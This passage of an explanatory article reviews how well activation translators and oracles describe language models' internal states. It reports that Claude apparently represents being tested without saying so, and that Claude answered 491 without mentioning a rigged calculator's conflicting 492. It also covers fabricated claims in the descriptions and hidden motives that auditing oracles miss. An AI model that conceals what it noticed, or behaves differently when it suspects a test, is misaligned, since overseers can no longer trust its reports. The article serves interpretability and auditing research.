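The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. In another experiment that avoided this problem, Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit named no particular answer, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something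 Claude used. But Claude's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In another case, the researchers used an older method, the attribution graph, to check the translator. They rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translator's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. The attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The translator was the quicker way to get a hypothesis, but the graph could show which information had produced the answer.

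The most widely reported result is that Claude sometimes appears to represent that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers steered Claude towards representing a test, and usually less common when they made test prompts more realistic, so the measure seems to track something real. But the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule that counts a whole transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test.

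### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. In the rhyme study, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. In the Opus 4.6 translator's descriptions, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

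The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to hope that training would remove such errors. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this holds only on average. A false claim may still help the reconstructor if it is related to the truth, as when the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates Korean history.

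Other researchers tested how far this can go by building translators for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, they told Claude to write false summaries for the first stage of training. The two translators ended up rebuilding activations almost equally well:

| First-stage summaries | Variance explained after the first stage | Variance explained at the end | Plausible statements at the end |
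|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

A statement counted as plausible if it was true of the text. The second translator's statements were implausible 99.3% of the time, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The ordinary translator's share of plausible statements also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%, while its reconstructions improved.

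One likely reason is that both translators usually named the last token of the text correctly, and much of the variation in these activations may depend on that token. A translator whose first-stage summaries described only the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also have followed the subject of the text closely enough for the reconstructor to learn the pattern.

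These translators were far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages probably do not apply to it. The experiments also showed that training removes some kinds of error. When every first-stage summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the call disappeared from the descriptions less than an eighth of the way through reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

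### Unspoken arithmetic

A translator that could reveal reasoning a model doesn't write down would do something no word list or probe can. Researchers tested this on about 900 competition mathematics problems, using translators for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, and the researchers read the translator's description of the last activation before each answer.

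Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. The descriptions mentioned the answer it was about to give in 84% of these cases, but singled it out from other candidates in only 42%. About three-quarters contained some hint of a method or calculation that could have led to the answer, and 16% contained something like a chain of reasoning. For the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, the descriptions never singled out the answer it was about to give. The results for Llama were similar, and those for Qwen were worse.

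The hints may not come from the model's reasoning. A verbalizer that can recover the problem from the activation could make up a plausible solution by itself. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problems without the activations and had it invent descriptions. The best of ten invented descriptions led to reconstructions about as good as those from the real description, although a single invented description usually did worse.

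The translators' reconstructions were also too imprecise for this task. For versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, all three translators' reconstructions were less accurate than the average activation across those versions. A translator can explain 70% of the variance across all kinds of text and still miss the difference between two similar sums, because most of that variance comes from much larger differences, such as whether the text is a recipe or a contract.

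These results don't show that the activations contained the reasoning. Gemma may have guessed some answers, or computed them in layers after the one the researchers examined. Larger models may also do more unspoken reasoning and have translators that are better at revealing it.

Oracles have a similar problem, because they can often answer by recovering the nearby text. Researchers tested an oracle for Qwen3-32B on short fragments of reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", which could come from work on a complete problem or on one with essential information missing. The oracle received only the activations for the fragment and was asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions of 53 out of 54 fragments, though those activations may not have contained the difference.

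The oracle did better when the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle's answers revealed the change while the model's text still looked normal to another language model. So oracles can get more from activations than the surrounding words reveal, but a correct answer does not prove that they have done so.

### Concepts that an oracle learns to leave out

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it worse at reading the information that matters. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle to name the secret word.

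The effect was clearest for copies trained only on the hint game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B found the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret found it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret found it only 35% of the time.

Probes could still detect the secret word in the activations of an oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle represented the word but did not report it. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore anything present in all its training examples, much as the translators stopped mentioning Carthage. The effect was weaker for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, because all the oracles did worse on those copies.

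This is a problem for auditors, because a hidden motive could be just as constant as a secret word. Auditors can still succeed. In the auditing game, the verbalizer sometimes revealed the hidden motive even though it started as a copy of the model that had it. But an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent, and auditors have reason to try an oracle trained on a different version of the model.

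### Attempts to make the descriptions more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because such claims are more often true. They also check important findings with other methods, as they did with the attribution graph. So researchers can use a translator mostly to generate hypotheses, and they still need the older tools to test them.

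Zhao and colleagues propose instead training a system to reconstruct the original text from an activation, without access to the questions that will be asked about it. A separate model then answers those questions using only the reconstructed text. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the mistake was already in the reconstruction.

During training, the system writes eight reconstructions of each text and learns to favor those that score higher. The score depends on whether another model can answer questions from the reconstruction, and on how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match the original. If the original has four names and numbers, and the reconstruction has three, of which two are right, the precision is 2/3 and the recall is 1/2, so this part of the score is their harmonic mean, about 0.57. An invented name lowers the score, whereas in an autoencoder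 the same name might help the reconstructor.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the average score on the test with questions about short texts from 46 to 61. The best earlier method scored 49. The system also invented patients' names much less often when it reconstructed medical summaries. But the model that judged the final test had also supplied the scores for training, which favours the new system. The reconstructions also became repetitive. In 28% of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, up from less than 1%.

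The method can reward accuracy because its output can be compared with the original text. But an auditor usually has that text already and wants to know what else the model represents. If the auditor reads that Claude suspects it is being tested, they have no original to compare that description with.
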